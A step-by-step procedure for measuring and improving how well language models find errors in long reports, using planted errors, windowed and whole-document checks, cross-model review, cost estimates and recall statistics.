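This procedure combines the remedies that require fewer resources. No published study has tested the whole procedure, so it includes a way for users to measure the recall they get.

1. Run ordinary programs first. A script can add up tables, recalculate percentages and find references to tables that don't exist.

2. Make a copy of the report and plant 30 errors in it, ten in each third. Include local mistakes, contradictions more than 4,000 tokens apart and deleted passages, and record the position of each. Check the copy separately from the original, because models often stop after a few reports and the planted errors could crowd out real ones.

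3. Make four whole-document calls, one each for figures and dates, definitions, conflicting statements and missing content. Put the instructions before and after the report, and ask for exact quotations.

4. Check for local errors in three windows of 16,000 tokens with an overlap of 500. Attach an outline and the report's definitions to each window, and state that an empty list is an acceptable answer.

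5. Extract figures, conditions, definitions and promises from the twelve 4,000-token windows. Group the entries with a program, and have the model compare each group.

6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 in fresh sessions with a model from another developer, and pool the reports.

7. Send each report to a new call with the quoted sentence, its surroundings and the evidence. A person then decides on the reports that remain.

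8. Count how many planted errors survived to the end, by type and by third.

Steps 3 to 5 use roughly 280,000 input tokens for each model on each copy. At $8 per million tokens, running two models on both copies costs about $9, excluding outputs and filtering calls.

If the procedure finds 18 of the 30 planted errors, recall is 60%, with a margin of about 18 points either way. With ten errors in each third of the document, the test can detect only a very large position effect, since a gap of 40 points between two thirds could be due to chance. Testing two more copies, with each type of error moved to a different third, would reduce the gap that chance could explain to about 25 points.

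The count by type is more useful for deciding what to change. If the checker misses mainly distant contradictions, the extraction instructions need improving. If it misses local errors, shorter windows or another pass may help. If it misses deleted passages, a person should go through the report's list of promises.
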